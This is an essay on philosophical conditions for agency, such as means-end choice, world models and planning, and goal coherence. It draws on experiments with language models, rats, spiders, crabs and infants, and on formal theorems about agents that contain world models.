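*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines the behaviour and internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, a model OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers gave it grids of text symbols showing walls, open squares, its own position and a goal. It had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one step at a time. They used 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and ran each ten times. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open grids to 66.6 per cent in dense mazes.

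They then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped its start and goal, none of which made it harder. These changes did not significantly affect performance, so the model had not just learned to favour certain directions or layouts. This is evidence of flexible pursuit, but it does not show that the model chose its steps by their expected results, since a fixed rule such as "move towards the goal unless there is a wall" would do as well on a rotated grid as on the original.

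The tasks with keys test means-end choice more directly. In one, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked its way. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were the best available. Fetching the key sometimes means moving away from the goal, so the simple rule would not have been enough. In another task, the researchers removed the door but left the key, so the model no longer needed the key to reach the goal. It still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Of its moves that were not the best available, 75 per cent took it towards the key.

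In a third task, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them passed over a useless key. The model picked up that key in 67.3 per cent of runs. This bias does not by itself show a failure of means-end choice, since taking the key added no steps. The detours for a useless key are stronger evidence of such a failure. The researchers suggest that these detours come from associations the model acquired in training, such as the role of keys in games. If so, they resemble a rat's habits, and they give no more reason to deny that the model can choose means than those habits give to deny that a rat can. The model also left the useless key alone in most runs where taking it required a detour.

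To find out what the model represented, the researchers used probes, small networks trained to extract a particular piece of information from another network's internal activity. Before the model began to reason in words, a probe that reconstructed the grid identified up to about 76 per cent of squares correctly. It placed the model's position and the goal within two squares of their true locations on average, but it recovered the walls poorly. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one.

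A second kind of probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its activity. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent by guessing. So the model's activity contained a little information about several moves ahead.

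A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers copied in internal activity from a run with the goal or the model in a different place, to see whether the model's move would change. Replacing the activity in one layer at a time did not change the move in any of 456 attempts, but replacing it in all layers together always changed it. The second result shows, unsurprisingly, that this activity as a whole controls the move, but it does not show that the map or plan found by the probes does.

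Even a map that guided the model's moves would meet only half of the condition, because it would represent where things are but not what they are worth. An outcome-devaluation test would help assess whether the model also represents value. For example, the researchers could tell the model partway through a run that the goal square had become worthless and another square now had value, then check whether its next move and the decoded plan changed together.

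## Planning with a model of the world

A rat can pass an outcome-devaluation test by representing only that pressing a lever produces a pellet. Many goals take several steps, and an animal that has never carried out the whole sequence has to work out where each step would lead. A condition stricter than means-end choice therefore requires a world model, which is information in the system that predicts what state will follow each action in each state. The system must also use this model to choose actions, which makes its control model-based rather than model-free.

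### Stored values and looking ahead

Suppose a rat's box has two exits. The left exit leads to room A, where the rat has always found 10 pellets, and the right exit leads to room B, where it has always found 2. After many visits, a model-free learner has stored the number 10 for "left" and 2 for "right". It goes left because 10 is larger, and it has no record of what lies behind either exit. A model-based learner has stored which room each exit leads to and how many pellets each room holds. When it has to choose, it calculates:

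value of action a = Σ P(s′ | a) × R(s′)

P(s′ | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and R(s′) is the reward there. Each exit leads to its room with certainty, so the values are again 10 and 2. Both learners go left, so an observer could not tell them apart.

Now the experimenter moves the 10 pellets from A to B, which leaves A empty and B with 12, and carries the rat into each room to see. The model-based learner changes two numbers, works out that left is worth 0 and right is worth 12, and goes right at the first opportunity. The model-free learner has values only for the exits, and it has not used an exit since the change, so it goes left. If each visit moves a stored value halfway towards what the rat found, it wastes three trips:

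| Trip after the move | Stored value of left | Stored value of right | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | Left | Right |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | Left | Right |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 | Left | Right |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2 | Right | Right |
| 5 | 1.25 | 7 | Right | Right |

Looking ahead takes more calculation than using stored values. With two actions at every step, there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten steps and more than a million of twenty, whereas choosing between two stored values takes one comparison. This difference is one common explanation of why animals form habits. Many programs mix the two methods, and *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) notes that the boundary between them is blurring.

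### Forward search and acting for reasons

In his work on learning from consequences, Butlin counted the game-playing network DQN, a model-free learner, as an agent. Butlin (2023) adds a higher grade of agency in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*. He argues that reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, while those that search forward through a model of their environment are capable of something we may reasonably call action for reasons.

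He argues that a model-based system chooses actions by representing which states they lead to and how good those states are. Such facts count in favour of an action, given the system's goals. In the example, "the right exit leads to B" and "B has 12 pellets" are what a person would mention if asked why she went right. The model-free learner has only a number for the exit, which summarises past visits but does not record where the exit leads.

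In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung objects that this is just what psychologists call goal-directed control, and that philosophers usually mean more by acting for a reason. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain may calculate possible outcomes using motor representations that she can neither reflect on nor consciously experience. It would be odd to call these representations her reasons. Dung proposes that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them is sufficient for acting intentionally, but he leaves open whether it is necessary.

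The objection counts more against the word "reasons" than against the planning condition. We can drop the word and require only that the forward search determine what the whole system does, which the calculations behind an arm movement usually don't. A more serious objection is that the planning condition may be too strict. *Model-Free RL Agents* argues that even model-free learners can have intentions, of the quick kind that people act on without deliberating. If that is right, forward search makes an agent more capable but isn't necessary for agency.

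### Modelling the outcomes of possible actions

Majid Davoody Beni, a philosopher at the Middle East Technical University in Ankara, argues in *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) that every agent must be able to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. He considers this ability the essential property of agency, as atomic number is of gold. He deliberately keeps the definition flexible so that it can cover artificial as well as natural agents.

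The same criterion appears, with verdicts on particular cases, in a paper he wrote with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, start from Friston's free energy principle, which describes organisms as keeping a quantity called free energy low:

F = −log P(o | m) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o, m)]

The first term is surprise, which is high when an observation o is improbable under the system's model m. An observation with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6. The second term measures how much the system's guess Q about the hidden state of the world, s, differs from what the model implies about s given the observation. An overheated animal can reduce F by concluding that it is hot, or by moving into the shade.

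So many systems fit this description that it cannot distinguish agents. Beni and Friston therefore reserve the more demanding kind of agency for systems that minimise *expected* free energy, which means that they predict what they would observe after each course of action and choose accordingly. On their account:

- A thermostat has only the goal-directedness of negative feedback.
- The weather has no goals, because it has no model of the consequences of action.
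- Evolution can look like a process of inference, but it does not plan.
- A single cell may have several levels of organisation, but it lacks advanced agency if its model does not reach into the future.
- An animal that anticipates the results of its behaviour does have agency of this kind.

The conclusion about cells seems right for a swimming bacterium. *E. coli* compares the concentration of food now with that of a few seconds ago, and changes direction less often when it is rising. This requires a short memory, but the bacterium doesn't have to predict anything.

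It is less clear whether the model has to be in the system or only in our description of it. Beni and Friston write that sophisticated systems "look as if" they evaluate the consequences of different choices, and they warn against assuming that features of such mathematical models literally exist in the system. If a system only has to be describable as planning, the criterion excludes nothing, because McGregor, timorl and Virgo proved that some set of beliefs and goals fits any system. The criterion excludes thermostats only if the model has to be part of the system and affect what it does.

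### A world model recovered from a policy

One might suspect that a world model is optional, and that a system could become just as capable by storing good responses. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so that a robot can keep looking instead of predicting. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this has a limit. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

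1. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities do not change over time.
2. The agent observes the state completely and does not act at random.
3. The agent accepts goals. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
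4. For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability. The number δ is its failure rate.

If n is greater than 1, the agent's policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound at depth 2 is 0.75, which is uninformative because a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. The bound falls to √(0.5 ÷ 9), or about 0.24, at depth 11 and to √(0.5 ÷ 90), or about 0.07, at depth 101. Long goals can make up for a high failure rate, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 also has a bound of about 0.07 at depth 1,001. But the theorem allows ignorance of rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound at depth 101 and failure rate 0.1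 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself.

The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a stiff button opens a door with an unknown probability, and the agent must press it ten times. Before starting, it commits to either "the door opens at most r times" or "the door opens more than r times", and it succeeds if it is right. If the true probability is 0.3, "more than 2" is right 62 per cent of the time and "at most 3" is right 65 per cent of the time. An ideal agent therefore chooses "more" when r is 2 and "at most" when r is 3. This switch shows that the door typically opens three times in ten, although the agent never states a probability.

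Richens and colleagues also tried this on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the fourth assumption. The recovered model was still fairly accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

Their second theorem concerns agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Nobody can work out any bound on the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is perfect. If an agent that wants a lamp on at once presses the left switch, we learn that the left switch is at least as likely to work as the right one, but the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.2 and 0.1.

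For a similar reason, the main theorem does not apply to a thermostat. A thermostat can be set to different temperatures, but it cannot be given a goal such as "warm the room, then let it cool, then warm it again". It also follows the same rule whether the boiler takes ten minutes or two hours to warm the room, so one cannot tell from the rule how long the boiler takes. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, makes the general point that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its goals never test.

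People sometimes cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 to show that thermostats contain models. The theorem is supposed to establish that every good regulator of a system is a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. That policy could be to do the same thing in every state, which hardly amounts to a model.

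### Agents that see only part of the world

Real agents rarely observe everything, and many act partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to such agents. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the options in each either-or goal would otherwise qualify without knowing anything. The bound is also weaker. For a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, it is about 0.59 at depth 11 and 0.12 at depth 101.

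Surprisingly, the result applies even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals in the proof refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. The best policy is to decide at the first step which outcome is more likely and then wander at random until the required events have happened. This requires knowing a probability but hardly any skill at navigating. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent in this world could perform perfectly without knowing anything about how the world's states change.

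Nayebi works with predictions about observations and so reaches a different conclusion. An agent that does well on average must have a memory that separates histories with different likely futures, but we cannot in general recover the hidden transition probabilities from that memory without further assumptions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) makes a related change by removing the label identifying the agent's task. Whatever the agent knows about the world must then be in its memory of what has happened so far.

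Nayebi also shows that a transition model can leave out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose two buttons each work half the time. If someone presses the left button and it fails, those probabilities don't determine whether the right one would have worked. That depends on whether one hidden fault affects both buttons or each has its own. Davoody Beni's "counterfactual" models presumably don't need this information, since a planner has to compare what would follow from each action before acting, not work out afterwards what another action would have done.

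### Containing a model and using it

Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning. Suppose the binders in which the clerks look up responses covered every goal as well as every history. Anyone could then calculate the transition probabilities by looking up the pages for a series of either-or goals and noting where the responses switch. The binders would contain a world model in the theorem's sense, but the clerks would predict nothing when they found a page, because the writers of the binders had already done the predicting.

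A recoverable world model is a condition on behaviour, so it cannot exclude a lookup-table system. To exclude the clerks, the condition has to require that the system use predictions when it chooses. Researchers can test this by altering the supposed model and checking whether the system acts as if the world had changed. If someone altered a planner's record of where the left exit leads, the planner would recalculate every plan that went through that exit, whereas altering one page of the binders would leave the other pages unchanged. A faithful copy of a brain would pass, since it looks ahead whenever the person it copies does.

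A system may use a model for some purpose other than prediction. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) treats model-based deliberation as a hallmark of genuine agency in several disciplines, and distinguishes it from "model-based reflex" systems, which add a simple internal model to fixed rules. An example might be a floor cleaner that remembers where it has already been but does not compare what would happen if it went left or right.

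### Looking ahead in rats, spiders and bees

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a version of the moved-reward test in 1930. One group of rats found food at the end of a maze every day, while another found none for the first ten days. The second group first found food on the eleventh day, and on the twelfth it made about as few errors as the first group. These rats had evidently learned the layout while the maze held no food. A learner that stored only the reward that followed each turn would have learned nothing during those ten days.

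The rat's hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded these cells while rats paused at a choice point. Cells for places ahead of the rat fired in sequence, first along one branch and then along the other, as if the rat were trying out both.

But activity that represents a path need not be a plan. In 2021 Anna Gillespie and colleagues found that the rapid replay of routes while a rat stands still did not predict where the rat would go next. The replay often covered places where the rat had found food before or had not been for a while, so some hippocampal sequences may maintain memories. In 2023 Chongxi Lai and colleagues provided more direct evidence that rats can control their hippocampal activity, by connecting it to a virtual-reality display. The rats could move themselves or an object to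 a goal in the display by activating the representation of that place, without walking there. Together with the behavioural evidence, this makes a good case that rats use a map to reach goals, though it is less certain how many steps ahead they look.

Some jumping spiders take long detours to reach the spiders they hunt. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson placed spiders of 15 species on a tower from which they could see two boxes, only one of which held prey. Water surrounded the platform below, and the only dry routes to the boxes were two roundabout walkways. Once a spider climbed down, it could no longer see the prey, and it sometimes had to pass the start of the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species chose the correct walkway more often than the wrong one.

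A simpler mechanism could explain part of this. Such spiders scan the possible routes with their main eyes before they set off. A spider that traced the walkway back from the prey would need to remember only where the walkway began, and would not need to compare the results of different actions. This would still be more like planning than a reflex, because the spider would use stored information about how places connect to choose a first step that may lead away from the prey.

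The evidence on bees is more disputed. When experimenters capture honeybees and release them in an unexpected place, the bees often fly home by fairly direct routes. Randolf Menzel and others take this as evidence that bees have a mental map. Critics reply that familiar landmarks and remembered flight directions could explain these flights. If the critics are right and agency requires planning, bees are not agents.

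### Infants and older children

Infants under one year old adjust their actions to what they will do next. In 2003 Laura Claxton, Rachel Keen and Michael McCarty found that ten-month-olds reached for a ball faster when they were going to throw it than when they were going to fit it into a tube. But the infants may have learned from practice how to pick things up before each kind of action. A stored routine would then explain the result without the infants comparing possible futures.

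Experiments designed to separate model-based from model-free choice have found model-based choice emerging surprisingly late. In 2016 Johannes Decker and colleagues used a two-stage game in which each first choice usually, but not always, led to a particular second stage. A model-based player who wins after an unusual transition should switch to the other first choice, because that one usually leads to the place where she won. A model-free player repeats the first choice she made before the win. Adolescents and adults showed signs of the model-based pattern, but children aged 8 to 12 did not. Claire Smid and colleagues later used a different version of the game and found model-based choices in children from the age of 5.

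A ten-year-old who fails the first game is clearly still an agent, and she can plan other things, such as a birthday party. The game also requires memory, attention and an understanding of odd rules, so failing it is weak evidence that she cannot plan. Infants, though, show no equally obvious success at planning elsewhere. They pull a cloth to get a toy, which takes one step of prediction, but there is little evidence that they compare longer sequences. Someone who is confident that infants are agents should therefore either treat planning as a mark of more developed agency or require only one step of prediction, which is hardly stricter than requiring means-end choice.

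### Planning inside neural networks

A network can learn to look ahead even if its designers never gave it a model. *ParaScopes* (2025) cites evidence of this in a network that plays chess. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network trained with a model-free method to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found internal representations of the moves it was going to make, and changing these representations steered the network towards a different plan. "Model-free" describes only the training method, so the label is not evidence of how the trained network chooses its moves.

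For language models, researchers have mostly asked whether a model prepares for words it has not yet written. Finding information about a future word is not enough to show this. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that one could predict the later output of a model that just wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that task requires no planning. They set two conditions: an internal representation of the future word must cause the model to write that word, and must also cause it to write earlier words that lead up to it. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "the capital of Texas", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the second condition probably fails. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes representations that are merely compatible with planning from places in the network where a plan actively shapes the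 output.

Hanna and Ameisen tested models of different sizes from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model has to factor in "accountant" before writing it. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the model with 14 billion parameters got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. Performance on those cases fell when the researchers switched off the internal features that represented the planned word. It rose sharply when they made these features five times stronger in cases a model had got wrong.

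This meets their definition of planning, but it extends only one word ahead. On rhyming couplets, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time and often identified one early, but there was little sign that the rhyme shaped the rest of the line. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) likewise reports that signs of planning fell steeply with distance in two other models generating random samples.

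Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found longer-range planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, then wrote a line that led up to that word. When they suppressed the representation, the model wrote a different line with a different rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, so larger current models may well plan further ahead than any of these models.

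Planning a word is different from predicting what an action will do. An agent about to delete a folder needs to represent that other programs will stop working, and studies of rhymes and articles don't address that. The grid-world study came closer. Its probes recovered a rough map and some later moves, but it did not establish that the model used either to choose its moves.

Language-model agents also plan in writing. An agent may note that deleting the folder would break a test, propose moving it instead, and then move it. If changing the written prediction changes the action, the prediction influenced the choice. The condition doesn't depend on whether the model stored the prediction as text or in its internal activity, just as a person who works out a route on paper is still planning. Agents that use their notes this way meet the condition, at least for those choices. When an agent acts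 without writing anything down, the published evidence makes planning plausible but does not settle how far ahead the agent looks.

### A heating system that looks ahead

The planning condition excludes ordinary thermostats and the crowd that imitates one with flags. It does not exclude a slightly better heating system. Suppose the householder wants the room to be at least 20 degrees at seven in the morning, with as few hours of heating as possible. At five o'clock the system considers what it could do in each of the next two hours. Its model is that an hour of heating adds 3 degrees and that the room loses a tenth of the difference between inside and outside every hour. It predicts the following temperatures for seven o'clock:

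| Five to six, six to seven | Cold night: 17 inside, 5 outside | Milder night: 19 inside, 9 outside |
|---|---|---|
| Off, off | 14.7 | 17.1 |
| Off, on | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| On, off | 17.4 | 19.8 |
| On, on | 20.4 | 22.8 |

It therefore heats for both hours on the cold night and waits until six on the milder one. Engineers call this model predictive control and use it in real buildings.

The system models the outcomes of its possible actions and chooses among them, so it seems to have the property that Davoody Beni considers essential to agency. Butlin's earlier condition excludes a planner whose programmer supplied everything, so whether he would count this system as an agent depends on how it got its model. But a heating system can estimate from its own records how fast the house warms and cools. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the estimate of plus 3 degrees would gradually turn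 negative, and the system would learn to leave the machine off. This version comes close to meeting Butlin's earlier condition, and the argument about forward search implies that it acts for reasons.

Five people can also carry out this procedure. Four of them each work out one row of the table with a pocket calculator, and the fifth opens the valve according to the cheapest row that reaches 20. This group meets the condition, although the hundred people who raise flags do not.

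One response is to require a model that serves many goals, just as the agents in the theorem have to pursue many goals. The heating system has one fixed goal, and its policy contains little information about anything except warming a room by morning. But a programmer could make it use the same model to keep the room below 25 degrees in summer, or to save fuel while the family is away, by changing only the line that scores the results. It is hard to see why adding a few more of these lines would turn an appliance into an agent. A minimum number of goals could also exclude simple animals, which may have few goals of their own.

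The other response is to accept the heating system as an agent within its very small world. Anyone who accepts the bottle-righting robot as an agent has little reason to reject the heating system, which looks further ahead. If this conclusion seems absurd, planning cannot be what the original three conditions were missing, because a few lines of arithmetic are enough for a system to plan.

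## Keeping several goals consistent

A further proposed condition on agency is coherence, which means that none of a system's actions undermines the aim of another. The heating system that looks ahead and the robot that stands bottles upright each have one goal, but animals and people have many, and a system with several goals can defeat itself even if it pursues each one well. Suppose an office has one thermostat that runs the heating whenever the room is below 21 degrees, and another that runs the cooling whenever it is above 19. At 20 degrees both machines run, and each undoes the other's work.

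### Shea's argument

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that many accounts of agency in AI systems have overlooked this condition. He distinguishes two kinds of account. For instrumentalists, such as followers of Dennett, a system represents a goal if its behaviour shows a certain pattern. For realists, it must contain internal states that represent the goal, and it must use them to work out what to do. The argument then has four steps:

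1. Instrumentalist accounts already require some coherence. If a system kept undoing its own work, its behaviour would not show the pattern that justifies ascribing goals to it.
2. Realist accounts do not require coherence. Each internal state can represent its own goal, whether or not the goals fit together.
3. Agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their goals from defeating one another, and they do behave with some coherence.
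4. Realist accounts of agency should therefore include such mechanisms.

The office illustrates the second step. Each thermostat has its own dial and metal strip, so a realist can find two goals in the system. But someone who watched only the room would struggle to say what temperature the system as a whole was trying to reach.

Shea's example is a person at a buffet who wants both food and social standing. He holds back from overeating because his friends would think less of him. This works only if he weighs the two goals fairly consistently. If he turned down a second plate to impress his friends and a minute later piled up three desserts in front of them, he would have given up some food and lost their good opinion anyway. Skill at planning would not prevent this, since he might choose the best means to whichever goal mattered most to him at each moment.

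Shea's argument applies to the three functionalist conditions if we read them as requiring internal states with the right causal roles, because that reading is realist. The third step of his argument is the weakest, since something can be characteristic of agents without being necessary for agency. After surgery that cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, some patients found one hand unbuttoning a shirt that the other had just buttoned, but these patients were surely still agents. Shea can accept this, because he regards substantial incoherence as normal in humans and treats coherence as a matter of degree. He adds that systems need coherence mechanisms more as their ways of choosing behaviour become more complex, because they then have more ways to work against themselves.

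### Three judges

A group can be incoherent even if every member is coherent. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. Under the law, he is liable only if there was a valid contract (p) and he did what it forbade (q).

| | Valid contract (p) | Forbidden act (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
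| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's opinions are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the general problem the discursive dilemma and presents it as a broader version of the doctrinal paradox, which legal scholars had already identified in courts. The three engineers deciding about a bridge were divided in the same way, and their committee avoided contradicting itself only because it did not also vote on the repair.

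Majority voting fails here because each majority is a different pair of judges. Judges 1 and 2 accept p, judges 1 and 3 accept q, and only judge 1 accepts both. Changing the number of votes required would not help. The statements "p", "q" and "not both" have two supporters each, and their denials have one each. If two votes are enough, the court accepts all three statements and contradicts itself. If two votes are not enough but the court must still take a position on every question, it has to accept "not p", "not q" and "p and q", which also contradict each other.

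List and Pettit proved a more general result in 2002. No procedure can always produce complete and consistent judgments if it accepts any consistent opinions from members, treats all members equally, and decides every statement by the same rule, using only the votes on that statement.

Majority voting can give a group inconsistent goals even when each member's goals are consistent. Suppose a residents' association has three members and cannot afford both a new roof and a new lift without raising its charges. The first member wants both and would pay more. The second wants only the roof, the third wants only the lift, and neither of them wants higher charges. Majorities then support the roof, the lift and no increase in charges. If the association acts on all three votes, it will sign contracts for the roof and the lift and be unable to pay for both.

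Pettit concludes that a group with purposes has to impose the discipline of reason on itself as a whole. One way to do this, which he and List describe in *Group Agency*, is to give members feedback on the group's decisions:

1. The members vote on a new proposal.
2. They check the result against what the group has already decided.
3. If there is a conflict, they work out which decisions they could change to remove it.
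4. They choose one of these changes, even if a majority supports every decision taken separately.

After voting against higher charges, the residents would notice the problem and might give up the lift, even though two of the three want it. A group that can do this is also better able to keep commitments a spokesperson makes for it, a capacity Pettit later lists among the elements of group agency.

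The association could also prevent contradictions with a fixed rule that earlier votes are final and settle later questions. But the outcome would depend on the order of voting. If the members voted on the roof and the lift first, they would have to raise the charges. If they voted on the charges and then the roof, they would have to do without the lift. Feedback allows them to change an earlier decision when they see what it leads to.

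### A mechanism for one goal

The coherence condition must require a mechanism that prevents or settles conflicts between goals. If coherence meant only the absence of conflict, an ordinary wall thermostat would be perfectly coherent because it has only one goal, while most people would not be. The thermostat has no such mechanism, so it fails the condition, as does the crowd that imitates it with flags.

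But the mechanism can be very simple. In the office, an electrician could install a switch that turns off the cooling whenever the heating is on. The two devices would no longer work against each other, and heating would always take priority. Adding this switch hardly seems enough to turn the two devices into an agent.

The condition may also exclude too much. A chess program whose only goal is to win would fail it, however far ahead the program looks, because it has no competing goals to weigh. One could reply that a system needs coherence mechanisms only to the extent that its goals might conflict. This weaker condition would admit both the chess program and the thermostat.

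A system with one goal can also undermine itself over time. If two fallen bottles are equally far away, the bottle-righting robot might start towards one, turn towards the other and never reach either. A rule that it must finish with the first bottle would solve the problem. The thermostat's gap between 19 and 21 degrees has a similar effect, since a device with a single threshold at 20 might keep switching the boiler on and off. If such rules count as coherence mechanisms, the original thermostat already has one.

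The clerks with binders can behave coherently if whoever wrote the binders was careful. But the clerks only look up pages and do not compare one goal with another, so they fail if the condition requires a mechanism inside the system that makes those comparisons. A faithful copy of a brain passes because it weighs whatever the original person weighs.

### Crabs, bees and infants

A simple animal may be able to weigh its goals too. A hermit crab lives in an empty sea-snail shell, which protects it from predators, and it rarely leaves one shell unless it has another. In 2009 Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood put some crabs in a kind of shell they prefer and others in a kind they like less, then gave them increasingly strong electric shocks inside the shells. According to *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, crabs left the preferred shells at an average of 17.7 volts and the others at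 14.99.

A simple reflex should not depend on how good the shell is. The crabs' first visible reaction, a kind of shrug, seemed to be a reflex by this test. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* reports that the type of shell did not affect the voltage at which it appeared. Whether the crabs left their shells, however, depended on both the shock and the value of the shell. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* notes that they were also less likely to leave if the water smelled of a predator.

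The researchers were interested in whether crustaceans feel pain, but the experiment is also good evidence that a crab can combine competing motives in one decision. The mechanism might be quite simple, with one signal for the shock and another for the shell pushing in opposite directions. The averages do not establish that an individual crab would make the same trade-off from one day to the next, which is the kind of stability Shea has in mind.

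In 1994 Sharoni Shafir offered honeybees artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much nectar they held, and some of the bees had circular preferences. A condition that required perfectly consistent preferences would therefore exclude those bees, but they would still meet one that required only some way of weighing depth against nectar.

Infants also seem to weigh competing considerations by the end of their first year. In 1985 James Sorce and colleagues placed 12-month-olds on a glass surface over an apparent drop, with a toy and their mother on the far side. Fourteen of 19 infants crossed when their mother looked happy, but none of 17 crossed when she looked afraid. Her face may have changed how dangerous they thought the drop was, but they still had to weigh that danger against the toy. The evidence for younger infants is thinner. Excluding them for being easily distracted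 would be a mistake, since adults can be easily distracted too.

### Preference consistency in language models

Researchers have tested whether language models' choices fit a single ranking of outcomes, which is a narrower kind of coherence. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of triples were cycles. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

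Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this conclusion more strictly. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 of the outcomes, ordered from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. The share of trials in which the model chose the version over the other outcome should never fall as the versions become more attractive. For example, a model that chose the fourth version in 50 per cent of trials and the fifth in 48 per cent would fail.

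Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 per cent of these sequences passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1 per cent when it could reason first. Yet when the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. They could tell which version was better but did not reliably apply that judgement when comparing the versions with something else.

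Larger models were not always more consistent. GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 per cent without reasoning, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score to 58.6 per cent but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7.

A model fails the test if its results dip even slightly once, but a model that does not respond to the improvements at all passes, because its choices never change. This may partly explain Opus 4.6's high score, since its average results stayed rather flat from the worst version to the best. The two studies also conflict less than they appear to, because three outcomes picked at random usually differ a great deal, and a model can rank them without a cycle and still be unreliable about small differences.

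Some inconsistencies may come from a model having several rankings rather than making random errors in following one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on four kinds of comparison, including jokes and moral dilemmas. If a model has one ranking and makes random errors, and it chooses A over B in 70 per cent of trials and B over C in 80 per cent, it should choose A over C in at least 80 per cent. Nearly all the models broke this rule more often than random error could explain. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete.

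A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better. GPT-OSS 20B's answers to the moral dilemmas behaved like a mixture of about four. Chawla and colleagues compare this to the voting paradox and describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts", though they do not claim to have found separate rankings inside it. If they are right, a language model has the same problem as the judges. In such experiments, the model usually answers each question without seeing its earlier answers, so it cannot notice when they contradict each other. The results are therefore better evidence about a model's dispositions across many conversations than about how well an agent manages its goals during one long task.

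Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, came closer to the crab experiment. They let three Claude models explore four virtual rooms containing letters about the model's favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. In some sessions, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2. In others, the favourite room paid 2 coins and the criticism room paid 20. Over 90 sessions, the models' stated preferences generally matched where they went, but more closely in some models and conditions than in others.

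### Preferences that depend on the prompt

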